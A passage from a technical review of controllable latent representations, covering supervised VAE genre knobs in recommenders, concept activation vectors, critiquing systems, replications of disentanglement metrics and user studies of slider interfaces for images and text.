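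For a panel of named controls, matching the words seems the better choice, because people will ask for "more action" and the calculation above suggests that a matched dimension can change action alone. The risk is that users will request combinations that were rare in the decoder's training data. With a correlation of 0.8, a user two standard deviations above average on both action and adventure is about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of the data, while one who is two above on action and two below on adventure is 6.3 away. Träuble and colleagues found that a model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. That is encouraging, but a decoder for shapes is very different from one for a catalogue of films. Users may also welcome some spillover between related genres, like that in the recommenders of Klenitskiy and colleagues.

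Independent dimensions are more useful for measuring how much each dimension contributes to a score. Suppose a film's score is the sum of a user's tastes for action and adventure. The variance of that score is 3.6. Each taste contributes 1, and their overlap contributes another 1.6 that belongs to neither. With the evenly mixed independent dimensions, each contributes exactly 1.8, so nothing is left unassigned, but the dimensions correspond only roughly to "action" and "adventure". Because the transformations are invertible, a system could use matched dimensions for its controls and independent ones for measuring contributions.

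Neither choice helps much with near-synonyms. If "sad" and "melancholy" had a correlation of 0.98, each of two independent dimensions would correlate at 0.77 with its own word and 0.63 with the other, and the data would include hardly any users who like one without the other. Merging the two, as Nema and colleagues did, loses a distinction that the data could barely support.

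## Moving one dimension: how much control results

Someone who turns up a control called "horror" expects horror films to move up the list. They probably also expect a small turn to have a small effect, musicals and documentaries to stay roughly where they were, and the new horror films to be ones they might enjoy. Control of any attribute can be tested against these four expectations. Nema and colleagues, who multiplied a dimension by numbers from −8 to 8, mostly tested the first two. Bhargav devised measures for all four.

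### A knob for each genre

Bhargav trained two kinds of VAE, each with 200 latent dimensions, on MovieLens-20M and on the Million Song Dataset, which covers 571,355 listeners and 41,140 songs. Bhargav used the cross-entropy loss of Locatello and colleagues to tie one dimension to each of 19 film genres, 21 song genres or 30 groups of song tags. The target for a genre was its share of the user's history. A user with 10 horror films among 40 had a target of 0.25 for horror, whereas Nema and colleagues' cut-off would have set it to 0.

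The models received labels for 0, 1, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of users. After Bhargav set some film users aside for validation and testing, almost 117,000 remained for training. Even one per cent of them is over 1,000 people, each with 19 values. For songs, one per cent is about 4,700 people.

A knob has positions from 0 to 1. The system converts the position into a latent value with the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the halfway position gives 0 and position 0.98 gives about 2.05. This value replaces the old one, whatever that was.

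To imitate a request for horror, Bhargav hides every horror film the user liked from the encoder. Suppose a user liked 5 horror films and 12 others. The encoder sees only the 12, and the NDCG of the 5 hidden films is 0.10. Turning the horror knob to its maximum raises it to 0.33, a gain of 0.23. This measure combines two of the tests, because the score rises only if the list contains horror films that this person liked. A second gain covers horror films the user has not rated. If this second gain is large compared with the first, the knob is promoting horror in general.

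To test for gradual change, Bhargav moves the latent dimension through 50 positions and computes the correlation between the position and the NDCG of the hidden films. To test for side effects, Bhargav repeats the calculation for films of two other genres: the one that occurs least often with the requested genre and the one that occurs most often with it. For these two genres, Bhargav counts a correlation of zero or below as good.

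The measures use 100 users per genre, each with at least five hidden items. They therefore describe people who already like the genre, not people trying it for the first time, although this preference is hidden from the encoder.

The β-VAE gave these results on films:

| Labelled users | Gain, liked films | Gain, unrated films | Correlation, requested genre | Correlation, most related genre | MIG | NDCG with no knob moved |
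|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | – | 0.018 | 0.374 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.85 | −0.53 | 0.021 | 0.381 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.086 | 0.381 |
| 50% | 0.231 | 0.080 | 0.89 | −0.64 | 0.136 | 0.370 |
| 100% | 0.222 | 0.077 | 0.86 | −0.65 | 0.148 | 0.368 |

Labels for 10 per cent of users gave four fifths of the largest gain. Bhargav interprets the last row as a sign that too many labels can harm control, but the fall from 0.231 to 0.222 is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

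Ranking accuracy fell slightly, from 0.374 without labels to 0.368 with all of them, although it was higher with 1 and 10 per cent of the labels. Some of this variation may come from β, which Bhargav chose separately for each row. All these figures are well below the 0.426 that Liang and colleagues reached on the same data, so they don't support Bhargav's remark that the model ranks as well as theirs.

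The TCVAE, the other kind of VAE, puts the extra penalty only on the total correlation. With labels for 1 per cent of users, its gain on films was −0.012, so the knobs did not work. With all the labels, it had the largest gain, 0.384, but its gain for unrated films was almost as large, at 0.363. When a genre has far more than 100 unrated films, the gain for unrated films is roughly the increase in their share of the top 100 places, with higher places counting more. The β-VAE's knob increased that share by about 8 percentage points, and the TCVAE's increased it by about 36.

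The correlations measure how steady a change is, but not how large. If NDCG rises in equal steps from 0.100 to 0.104, the correlation is 1. If it jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 at the second of five positions and stays there, the correlation is only 0.71. The slight decline in the table as labels increase may therefore mean that the knob reaches its full effect earlier in its range.

The negative correlations also show only that the most related genre fell steadily as the knob was turned up, not how far it fell. Bhargav counts this fall as a success because the top of a list has limited places, but a user who asks for more action may still not want adventure films to move down the list.

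### Why songs were harder

On songs, the β-VAE's knobs had strong but less selective effects.

| Targets | Labelled users | Gain, liked songs | Gain, unrated songs | Correlation, requested | Correlation, most related | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | 1% | 0.083 | 0.154 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Genres | 10% | 0.356 | 0.456 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Genres | 50% | 0.469 | 0.682 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
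| Genres | 100% | 0.485 | 0.780 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.418 |
| Tags | 1% | 0.041 | 0.252 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.011 |
| Tags | 10% | 0.157 | 0.503 | 0.79 | −0.18 | 0.023 |
| Tags | 50% | 0.189 | 0.555 | 0.82 | −0.19 | 0.085 |
| Tags | 100% | 0.187 | 0.576 | 0.82 | −0.13 | 0.224 |

With genres as targets, turning up one genre also tended to raise others. Even the least related genre rose, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.29. This did not happen with tags. With either kind of target, songs the user had never played rose more than songs they liked. With all the genre labels, turning up a genre's dimension must have filled most of the top 100 with that genre. Bhargav points out that people might well enjoy songs they have not yet heard, so the figures may overstate how impersonal these lists are.

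Disentanglement scores did not predict control. When the share of users with song genre labels rose from 50 to 100 per cent, the MIG rose from 0.039 to 0.418, but the gain hardly changed. On films, with labels for half the users, the TCVAE had a lower MIG (0.060) than the β-VAE (0.136) but a larger gain.

The MIG is a poor measure here. Bhargav scored the film labels against themselves, as if they were a perfect latent vector, and got only 0.20, presumably because the genres often occur together.

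Without the KL penalty, labels alone were enough to give control over film genres, but not over song genres. On films, the gains stayed at 0.20 to 0.22, but NDCG fell to about 0.26, a large loss of accuracy. On song genres, the gain with all the labels fell from 0.485 to 0.138.

Part of the tension between a strong effect and a personal one follows from the decoder. It has a single layer, so before the softmax the score of item $i$ is a weighted sum of the latent dimensions:

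$$s_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}z_j.$$

Raising $z_j$ by $\Delta$ adds the same amount, $w_{ij}\Delta$, to item $i$'s score for every user. Two users get different horror films only because their other dimensions already gave those films different scores. As $\Delta$ grows, the added amount outweighs those differences and everyone's list approaches the same order, so a large increase can remove the personalization that a moderate one preserves.

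### A readable encoder does not guarantee control

A recommender can produce a list from any latent vector, because any set of scores ranks the items. A decoder that generates music can fail more visibly. Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement enough?*, used computer-generated two-bar melodies with nine factors: the tonic, the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each bar, and whether each of four chords runs up or down.

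They trained VAEs with three kinds of label loss, using labels for every training melody. The S2-VAE uses the cross-entropy of Locatello and colleagues, the I-VAE attaches a linear classifier to each labelled dimension, and the AR-VAE uses a loss computed across a batch of melodies. All three reconstructed melodies with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also scored similarly on measures of separation, including the MIG, and much better than a β-VAE trained without labels.

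To measure control, Pati and Lerch took 1,024 melodies and moved each labelled dimension to six values within the range that the encoder had produced. They decoded the results and counted the changes:

$$A(m,n) = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\big[a_n(z_i^m) \neq a_n(z)\big].$$

Here $a_n(z)$ is the value of factor $n$ in the melody decoded from $z$, and $z_i^m$ is the latent vector after the $i$-th change to the dimension for factor $m$. The bracket is 1 if the factor changed and 0 if it did not. With good control, the count is high only when $m$ and $n$ are the same factor. The I-VAE and the S2-VAE came much closer to this than the AR-VAE, although all three separated the factors about equally well.

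Pati and Lerch then compared where the encoder placed real melodies with what the decoder produced from each place. All three encoders sorted the melodies neatly by factor, but the decoders did not follow the same arrangement:

- Moving the I-VAE's rhythm dimension produced only 5 of the 28 rhythms, and not in the encoder's order.
- Moving the AR-VAE's scale dimension did not change the scale at all.
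- The S2-VAE's rhythm changed gradually, as intended, but its scale also changed when they moved an unlabelled dimension.

These failures are possible because the label loss applies to the encoder's means, while the decoder only has to reconstruct the melodies. Suppose dimension 3 encodes the scale, but dimensions 6 and 7 also encode it jointly, with the same sign for major and opposite signs for blues. A decoder that uses dimensions 6 and 7 to determine the scale reconstructs every melody correctly, but moving dimension 3 has no effect. The MIG would not reveal the problem because it measures one dimension at a time, and neither 6 nor 7 alone contains any information about the scale.

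The decoder also learns only from vectors that the encoder produces. Changing only one number can create a vector unlike any of these, and training does not determine what the decoder does with it. Pati and Lerch call the regions containing such vectors "holes". They decoded 10,000 points from each latent space and calculated how often the factors had valid values, such as a scale that exists in the data. The average was 54 per cent for the S2-VAE, 45 per cent for the I-VAE and 24 per cent for the AR-VAE. They conclude that separation depends on a strong encoder and control on a strong decoder, which fits what Nie and colleagues found with their GAN.

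Models of recorded music often use two vectors, one for timbre and one for structure such as pitch and rhythm, so that a person can play one recording's notes with another's instrument. Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, retrained three such models. They measured leakage by training a simple classifier on one vector, then on both, and comparing the accuracy. In one model, the classifier identified the chord type 46 per cent of the time from the structure vector, and adding the timbre vector changed its accuracy by 31 percentage points. In all three models, the timbre vector contained information about tempo. Someone who borrows a recording's timbre might therefore borrow some of its tempo too, though the experiment did not test the generated sound.

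Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues cite Pati and Lerch for the view that disentanglement is necessary but not sufficient for control. There is strong evidence that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is too strong if disentanglement means one dimension per attribute, because Bhargav's film knobs worked at a low MIG and other recommenders steer along directions that combine many dimensions.

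One remedy is to train the altered output directly. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) represents a racing driver's skill as a vector with a separate slice for each of six subskills, such as vehicle handling and gaze control, which are scored using drills. During training, the method replaces one slice of a driver's vector with a donor driver's and predicts the resulting driving. A second network has to recover the donor's score for that subskill from the predicted driving, so a slice that has no effect on the driving raises the loss.

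Schrum and colleagues trained their model on 1,545 simulator laps by 95 people. It scored 0.93 on how far each swap's effect stayed within the intended features, compared with 0.63 for an autoencoder that used the drill scores to constrain its latent vector but made no swaps. They conclude that labels alone are not enough for selective control. However, their model also builds its predictions by blending novice and expert laps, so the swaps may not explain the whole gap. Without the swaps it still scored 0.89, a difference well within the margin of error. The swaps had a clearer effect on how well each slice matched its own subskill, raising that score from 1.24 to 3.25.

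### Moving along a direction

A recommender can also offer control over attributes that have no dimension of their own. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) start from a trained recommender that represents each user by a vector $u$ and each film by a vector $v_i$, and predicts a rating by the dot product $u\cdot v_i$. They look for a direction $c$ in this space along which films become, say, more violent. Such a direction is a "concept activation vector", an idea from work on image classifiers.

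The labels are ordinary user tags. If a person tagged film $i$ "violent" and gave film $j$ other tags but not that one, the method treats $i$ as the more violent of the two. It then chooses $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\log\big(1+e^{-c\cdot(v_i-v_j)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|c\|^2.$$

The first term is small when $c\cdot v_i$ is well above $c\cdot v_j$, and the second keeps $c$ from growing too large. Each pair comes from a single person because two people may agree on which film is more violent but disagree on how violent a film must be to count as "violent".

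In a recommender of this form, the effect of moving a user along the direction is exact:

$$(u+\alpha c)\cdot v_i = u\cdot v_i + \alpha\,(c\cdot v_i).$$

Each film's predicted rating changes in proportion to its own score for the attribute. Suppose film A has a predicted rating of 3 and a violence score of 2, while film B has a predicted rating of 4 and a violence score of 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, film A rises to 4.2 and overtakes film B. This works however entangled the other dimensions are, provided that $c\cdot v_i$ measures only violence. If it also measures a film's age, for example, the ratings of older films will change too.

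Göpfert and colleagues checked this on MovieLens-20M with 50-dimensional vectors and 164 frequently used tags. The directions put 80 per cent of held-out pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 91 per cent for "sci-fi" and 78 per cent for "funny". As a control, they invented a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which nobody's taste depends on. A single direction for this tag did little better than chance. A designer can therefore treat a failed fit as a sign that the recommender has not learned the attribute.

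When a single direction represents violence, more violence must always raise a user's predicted rating or always lower it, so the model cannot capture a preference for moderately violent films. To get around this, Göpfert and colleagues also looked for directions in a hidden layer of the network that produces the film vectors. This raised average accuracy only from 80 to 82 per cent, but it helped more with some tags, such as "dystopia", where people may want a moderate amount of the quality.

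People may also use the same word in different senses. One experiment tested this by merging the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, "funny", which each user applied in only one of the three senses. A single direction for all users ordered 71 per cent of the pairs correctly. A method that grouped users by how they used the tag, and gave each group its own direction, ordered 87 per cent correctly. A labelled dimension in a VAE would have the same problem.

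These accuracies show how well the directions read an attribute. Göpfert and colleagues also report that critiquing with these directions improved recommendations. In recommenders that multiply two vectors, the formula above closely links reading and control. The link is weaker when many layers follow the altered vector, as in the language models that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Critiques in a conversation

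Critiquing systems let a person correct recommendations over several turns. Many take their vocabulary from keyphrases in reviews, such as words for a beer's taste. *Latent linear critiquing* adds keyphrases to an existing recommender. As *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* (2021) explains, it fits a linear regression that predicts each user's vector from how often the user mentioned each keyphrase. The regression thereby gives every keyphrase a vector $b$ in the same space as the users. After $T$ critiques the user's vector becomes a weighted average,

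$$\tilde z = \lambda_0 z_u + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t b_t.$$

At each turn, an optimiser chooses the weights to separate the scores of items with the criticised keyphrase from the scores of other items. This works fairly well but is slow. Another method, keyphrase activation vectors, also accepts positive critiques, which ask for more of something.

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Fast Multi-Step Critiquing for VAE-based Recommender Systems*, replace the optimiser with a learned step. Their model, M&Ms-VAE, has one encoder for the user's history and another for the user's keyphrases. They train the encoders both together and separately, so the keyphrase encoder can turn a single critique into a latent vector. A small extra network then blends this vector with the user's.

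They train the blending network on invented critiques. For each item a user liked, they pick a keyphrase that doesn't apply to it and pretend that the user complained about that keyphrase. If $r^0_i$ and $r^1_i$ are item $i$'s scores before and after the critique, the loss is

$$\sum_{i\in I^+}\max\big(0,\,h-(r^0_i-r^1_i)\big)+\sum_{i\in I^-}\max\big(0,\,h-(r^1_i-r^0_i)\big).$$

The items with the keyphrase, $I^+$, should fall by at least the margin $h$, and the rest, $I^-$, should rise by at least $h$. The loss treats all items in $I^-$ alike, so only the user's original vector keeps the new list personalized.

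Antognini and Faltings tested M&Ms-VAE on reviews of beers, music, restaurants and hotels. A simulated user looked for one item among 300 and could make up to ten critiques, each a complaint about a keyphrase that didn't apply to that item. The methods usually brought the item into the top 20 in more than half of the searches, taking fewer than six turns on average. M&Ms-VAE did significantly better than latent linear critiquing in 10 of 12 combinations of data set and critiquing style, and processed each critique about 7.5 times faster on the same kind of processor.

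Reaching the target in few turns is good evidence that the critiques work and that the results suit the user. It provides little evidence about whether the change is gradual or what else changes with it, because users of this system cannot set the strength of a critique.

M&Ms-VAE also let users ask only for less of an attribute. *Positive and Negative Critiquing for VAE-based Recommenders* (2022) extends it to let them ask for more, and uses a separate record of the keyphrases each user dislikes. The extended model did significantly better than the original on two data sets with both kinds of critique, which suggests that asking for less of an attribute is not just the reverse of asking for more.

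The methods differ a good deal in the labels they need.

| Method | What it moves | Labels | To add an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised dimension, as in Bhargav | One latent dimension | Genre or tag shares for some users | Retrain the recommender |
| Latent linear critiquing | The user vector, towards a keyphrase | Keyphrases from users' reviews | Refit the regression |
| Concept activation vector | The user vector, along a direction | Tags from some users on some items | Fit one more direction |
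| M&Ms-VAE | The user vector, by a learned blend | Keyphrases from reviews, plus invented critiques | Retrain the model |

Review keyphrases provide a lot of supervision. The average user in the beer data had 1,216 keyphrase mentions. M&Ms-VAE can tolerate some missing data. When half of its training users had only a history or only keyphrases, its ranking accuracy fell by 9 per cent on average. Antognini and Faltings did not report how well critiquing worked under those conditions.

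For an existing recommender, a direction is probably enough if the attribute influences people's ratings, users mean roughly the same thing by its name, and each user wants either more or less of it. A supervised dimension has the advantage that its value can serve directly as a slider position. But each one takes up a place in the latent vector, so there can't be more such sliders than dimensions.

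### Faces and sentences

Recent image models use whole vectors for control, where early VAEs used single dimensions. *Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) changes the emotion in a picture of a face while keeping the person recognisable. It represents emotion and identity by separate vectors, which are trained to be perpendicular. Training also makes the distances between emotion vectors match those on a map that arranges emotions by how pleasant and intense they are, so that a path between two emotions passes through related ones. The vectors feed an existing image generator that stays mostly unchanged.

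Their measures come close to the four tests: whether the picture shows the requested emotion, whether the change is smooth, whether the face still belongs to the same person, and which results people prefer. They report consistent gains in control and in preserving identity over existing editing methods. Another score checks that a path follows the map of emotions, but training already enforces this, which partly guarantees a good result. The supervision is also heavy, with emotion and identity recorded for nearly 30,000 training examples.

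Sentences are harder to change smoothly because words are discrete. Pati and Lerch note that others have found holes in the latent spaces of text models too. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, adds a small invertible network to a frozen sentence autoencoder and trains the network with labels for semantic roles and their content, such as an animal performing the action. This gives more localised control over the wording in Zhang's examples of moving from one sentence to another. Another of Zhang's models replaces each word's vector with an entry from a learned codebook. The decoder then receives only word vectors from the codebook, which should remove one source of holes, although the combination of entries can still be new.

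### Several dimensions at once

Bhargav suggests that users could move several knobs together but leaves this for future work. In recommenders with a single-layer decoder or a product of two vectors, the combined effect on the scores is exactly the sum of the separate effects, which partly answers what moving several knobs would do. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of pairs of sparse features in language models were also nearly additive.

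Adding effects makes it possible to cancel a side effect. Suppose the directions for horror and thrillers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and a typical film of each genre lies along its direction. Moving a user by $c_1$ raises the score of a typical horror film by 1 and that of a typical thriller by 0.8. The combined movement

$$\Delta = \frac{c_1 - 0.8\,c_2}{1-0.8^2}$$

raises the horror film by 1 and leaves the thriller where it was. The price is a step 1.67 times as long, which takes the user further from the vectors the recommender was trained on. The correlated tastes behind such overlaps can't be cancelled as easily when the decoder has several layers, since the side effect may then depend on where the user starts.

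Two requests can also combine in a way the user did not intend. If a user turns up the knobs for both horror and comedy, each film's score rises by the sum of its two weights. A horror comedy with a weight of 1 on each gains 2, while a pure horror film with a weight of 1.5 gains 1.5. The list therefore fills with horror comedies, though the user may have wanted some horror films and some comedies.

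In a conversation, the difficulty is preserving the influence of the user's original tastes. If a system averages the user's vector and all the critiques equally, the user's vector has a weight of one tenth after nine critiques. Averaging the critiques first, then averaging the result with the user's vector, keeps the weight of the user's vector at one half. In the simulations of Antognini and Faltings, both methods did worse than latent linear critiquing and M&Ms-VAE.

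Antognini and Faltings also tried to train their blending network on many critiques at once. They gave up because the number of combinations grows exponentially and their synthetic data could not cover them. They note that recommenders that learn from whole sessions need millions of real sessions. Labels for a few hundred or a few thousand users may be enough for changing one dimension to have an effect, but they contain few examples of any particular combination of requests.

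## Replications and studies with people

Most of the results for recommenders so far come from the researchers who designed the models. Dervishaj and colleagues checked some of them independently. They trained five recommenders without labels on four data sets, with five random seeds each, and measured disentanglement against tag clusters or shelf names. The five were PureSVD (a plain matrix factorisation), a denoising autoencoder (which learns to repair damaged viewing histories), the VAE of Liang and colleagues, a β-VAE and MacridVAE. The table shows their DCI disentanglement scores beside those that Nema and colleagues published.

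| Model | MovieLens-1M, earlier | MovieLens-1M, rerun | Children's books, earlier | Children's books, rerun | Amazon CDs, rerun | Yelp, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | – | 0.157 | – | 0.122 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.131 | 0.226 | 0.191 |
| Standard VAE | 0.361 | 0.186 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 0.219 |
| β-VAE | 0.745 | 0.131 | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
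| MacridVAE | – | 0.121 | – | 0.159 | 0.202 | 0.221 |

Dervishaj and colleagues compare their score of 0.188 for the β-VAE on MovieLens-1M with the earlier paper's 0.745. The 0.188 seems to be their Yelp score copied into the wrong place, since their full results list 0.131 for MovieLens-1M. Both scores are far below 0.745.

The change in the models' ranking matters more than the size of the gap. In the earlier paper, the β-VAE scored twice as high as the standard VAE on MovieLens-1M. In the rerun, it scored lower than the standard VAE on all four data sets. Matrix factorisation, which is not designed to separate tastes, had the highest disentanglement on two data sets and the highest completeness on all four.

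The mismatch could have several causes. Dervishaj and colleagues could not get the original code, even after asking for it, and trying other classifiers did not bring the scores closer. They counted every rating as a 1, so a film the user hated looked the same as one the user loved, whereas the earlier work counted only high ratings. They also had to rebuild the factors from tags and shelf names, which involves cut-offs, a clustering step and some merging by hand.

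Tuning probably mattered too. Nema and colleagues had selected their models for disentanglement as well as accuracy, whereas the rerun's settings, including β and the number of latent dimensions, were all tuned for ranking accuracy alone. Liang and colleagues had found that ranking was best with β below 1, so tuning for accuracy among values above 1 would tend to select one that produces little disentanglement.

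The rerun is therefore good evidence that the published description is not enough to reproduce the published scores, and weaker evidence that those scores were wrong. It also leaves out the supervised model, so it doesn't test the claim that about 100 labels per attribute are enough.

Ranking accuracy was easier to reproduce, at least on MovieLens-1M. The largest difference there, a 10 per cent drop in NDCG for the β-VAE, seems to come from another copying error. Dervishaj and colleagues list the earlier paper's NDCG as 0.454 and its recall as 0.411, but 0.411 was the NDCG. With the right figure, the drop is about 1 per cent. On children's books, NDCG was 15 to 28 per cent lower than in the earlier paper.

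MacridVAE ranked items best on all four data sets, although its disentanglement on MovieLens-1M was the lowest of the five. Across all runs, disentanglement and accuracy were significantly correlated in one analysis but not in another. These results don't support the idea that separating tastes improves recommendations, or that it must make them worse. They cover only models with 20 or fewer dimensions, trained without labels.

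### An interpretability score with the same ingredients

Dervishaj and colleagues also report that more disentangled models were more interpretable, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. They measured interpretability using the same classifiers as the DCI scores. These classifiers predict each factor from the user's latent vector. The researchers used LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for explaining predictions, to estimate how much each latent dimension influenced each classifier. The interpretability score is high when different classifiers rely on different dimensions.

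Disentanglement is high under almost the same condition. Suppose the horror classifier puts 0.8 of its weight on dimension 1 and 0.2 on dimension 2, and the comedy classifier does the reverse. Each dimension's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72, so disentanglement is $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$. The interpretability score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights $s_1$ and $s_2$:

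$$\mathrm{JS}(s_1,s_2) = H\Big(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(s_1)+H(s_2)}{2} = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28.$$

With two factors whose weights each add up to 1, the two formulas always give the same number. With 20 factors they differ somewhat, because the interpretability score averages over pairs of factors, and the weights also come from different methods. But much of the correlation still results from the similarity of the formulas. It shows mainly that different ways of measuring a dimension's importance agree. Dervishaj and colleagues overinterpret it as confirmation that MacridVAE encodes what users want, because no person tried to interpret anything.

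### High scores that people would not give

Researchers working with images had found earlier that a model can score well even when its latent dimensions don't look well separated. The first score for the β-VAE, from Higgins and colleagues, uses pairs of pictures that share one factor. A classifier receives the difference between the two latent vectors in each dimension and predicts the shared factor. Kim and Mnih describe a model that represented position and size but did not represent rotation, and still got a perfect score. When position and size both differ, the classifier can identify rotation as the shared factor by elimination.

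*Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) retrained such models on pictures with five factors and got almost perfect scores. When the researchers looked at what each dimension did, they generally found that the models had learnt only two of the five factors well, and even those two were possibly entangled.

Later scores avoid this flaw but have also been questioned. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that the usual scores can be low for a representation that meets the definition of disentanglement and high for one that doesn't. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues sort the scores into three families, based on interventions, predictors or information, and say that little is known about what the scores measure. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), people cannot easily tell what a difference between two scores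 means, even by looking at pictures from the best models.

### Rebuilding a picture with unlabelled sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, compared the scores with what people could do. Each participant saw a starting picture, a target picture and one unnamed control for each latent dimension. Moving a control changed the picture immediately, and a percentage showed how closely it matched the target. The participant had to reach a 90 per cent match, but could move on after trying for 30 seconds. People who work out what each control does should reach the required match faster and more often.

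The study used the white shapes of dSprites and a set of curves called Sinelines, each a straight line plus a wave. Both data sets have five factors. Participants worked with an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose controls were the real factors. Fifteen people recruited online did the task on each data set.

| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets reached | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
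|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Within each data set, the models rank in the same order by share of targets reached as by disentanglement scores. This is some of the best evidence that the scores are related to human understanding.

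The agreement is rough, though. Both VAEs have a disentanglement score of 0.40, but people found the one for curves as easy as the ground truth and the one for shapes nearly as hard as the autoencoder. Comments from two participants who thought aloud during the task suggest a likely reason. One found that two controls in the VAE for shapes both moved the object diagonally. The other found that in the VAE for curves, one control set the slope and another the height. The MIG is somewhat higher for the curves, which is consistent with people finding them easier. Ross and colleagues also added up how far people were from the target over the whole attempt, and by this measure the VAE for shapes was slightly worse than the autoencoder. Even when the model had a perfect score, people missed a quarter of the targets for shapes.

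In a second task, participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high, using sample pictures of each level as a guide. For the curves, they were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the ground truth. The ground truth included the phase of the wave, whose lowest and highest values look the same. The autoencoder's sample pictures within each level were so alike that people could match new pictures to them by eye. So people can correctly predict a dimension's value, which is the usual test of its name, without knowing what the dimension means.

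Ross and colleagues then tested handwritten digits, whose only recorded factor is the digit itself. They lowered the required match to 75 per cent and gave each of five small models to 15 people. Participants reached 38 per cent of the targets with an autoencoder, 40 per cent with a VAE, 51 per cent with a GAN designed to separate factors, and 62 per cent with a VAE that penalises total correlation. They did best, at 73 per cent, with a version of that last model in which labels tied one control to the digit. They also rated this version clearly the easiest, at 3.4 compared with 5.0 for the version without labels (lower is easier).

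The labels may have helped with the unlabelled controls too. Ten students tried some of these models while thinking aloud, and five of them used the small versions, which had five dimensions. The names they gave one unlabelled control in the supervised model included "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew". In the version without labels, the names were more often about digits, such as "4-5-3", which suggests that the digit was still mixed into those controls. But students rated their understanding of the supervised model only 2.4 out of 5 when it had ten dimensions, compared with 3.6 when it had five, and most recommenders have more than ten.

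The online results for digits probably understate the differences between models, because Ross and colleagues left out anyone who reached no target. This exclusion and similar losses removed more than half of the participants who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The percentage on the screen was another weakness, because participants who couldn't understand the controls often moved one slider at a time and watched whether the number rose. One of them said this took so little thought that a person could hold a conversation while doing it. Most of the ten students also complained that the percentage didn't match how similar the pictures looked to them.

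Other researchers have used the same kind of task to compare interfaces. *GANSlider* (2022) reports that people can rebuild pictures with unlabelled sliders. Each extra slider added a roughly constant number of actions, even though the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of sliders. Small previews beside each slider made people's choices more deliberate.

*LatentGandr* (2026) tested whether better directions help. Its method finds the main directions of variation among similar pictures, while GANSlider uses the same directions for all pictures. On stored data, six of the new directions captured pictures better than eight of the old ones. Fifteen students then used both systems, each with eight dimensions, to rebuild six pictures of wild animals. They came about as close to the targets with either system, but needed more actions and more time with LatentGandr. They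 found both systems somewhat opaque, and several complained that one slider changed several features at once. Some asked for names on the sliders.

### Sliders for text

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, gave people named sliders for controlling a language model's writing. Their system has a small language model write 30 versions of a text and finds up to three directions along which the model's internal vectors vary most. A second language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". Moving a slider adds its direction to the small model's internal vector as it writes.

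Sixteen regular users of AI writing tools revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by typing requests. Before seeing the sliders, they wrote down what they wanted to change.

| Measure | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, 1 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Effort, 1 to 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration, 1 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Success in their own view, 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes per text | 5.7 | 3.2 |
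| People who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The ratings are medians. The sliders clearly saved effort but gave no clear advantage in control. People who preferred typing said it let them explain exactly what they wanted. The full system lets people type requests while using the sliders, but this experiment did not, which probably put the sliders at a disadvantage.

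Participants mostly agreed that the names described what the sliders did, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that each slider changed *only* what its name described, with a median of 4.5, which was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale.

Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered, yet all of them said they wanted those changes. One person who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable found a slider called "Dissonance" and said they couldn't have described it themselves. So finding directions without labels can be useful when people don't know what to ask for, but it is less reliable when they do. In an earlier test of the same method, eight people made 245 requests for changes in style, and the two main directions covered only about 44 per cent of the kinds of change they asked for.

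The only evidence of success is the participants' own opinions. Nobody else checked whether the finished texts had changed in the way participants had said at the start that they wanted.

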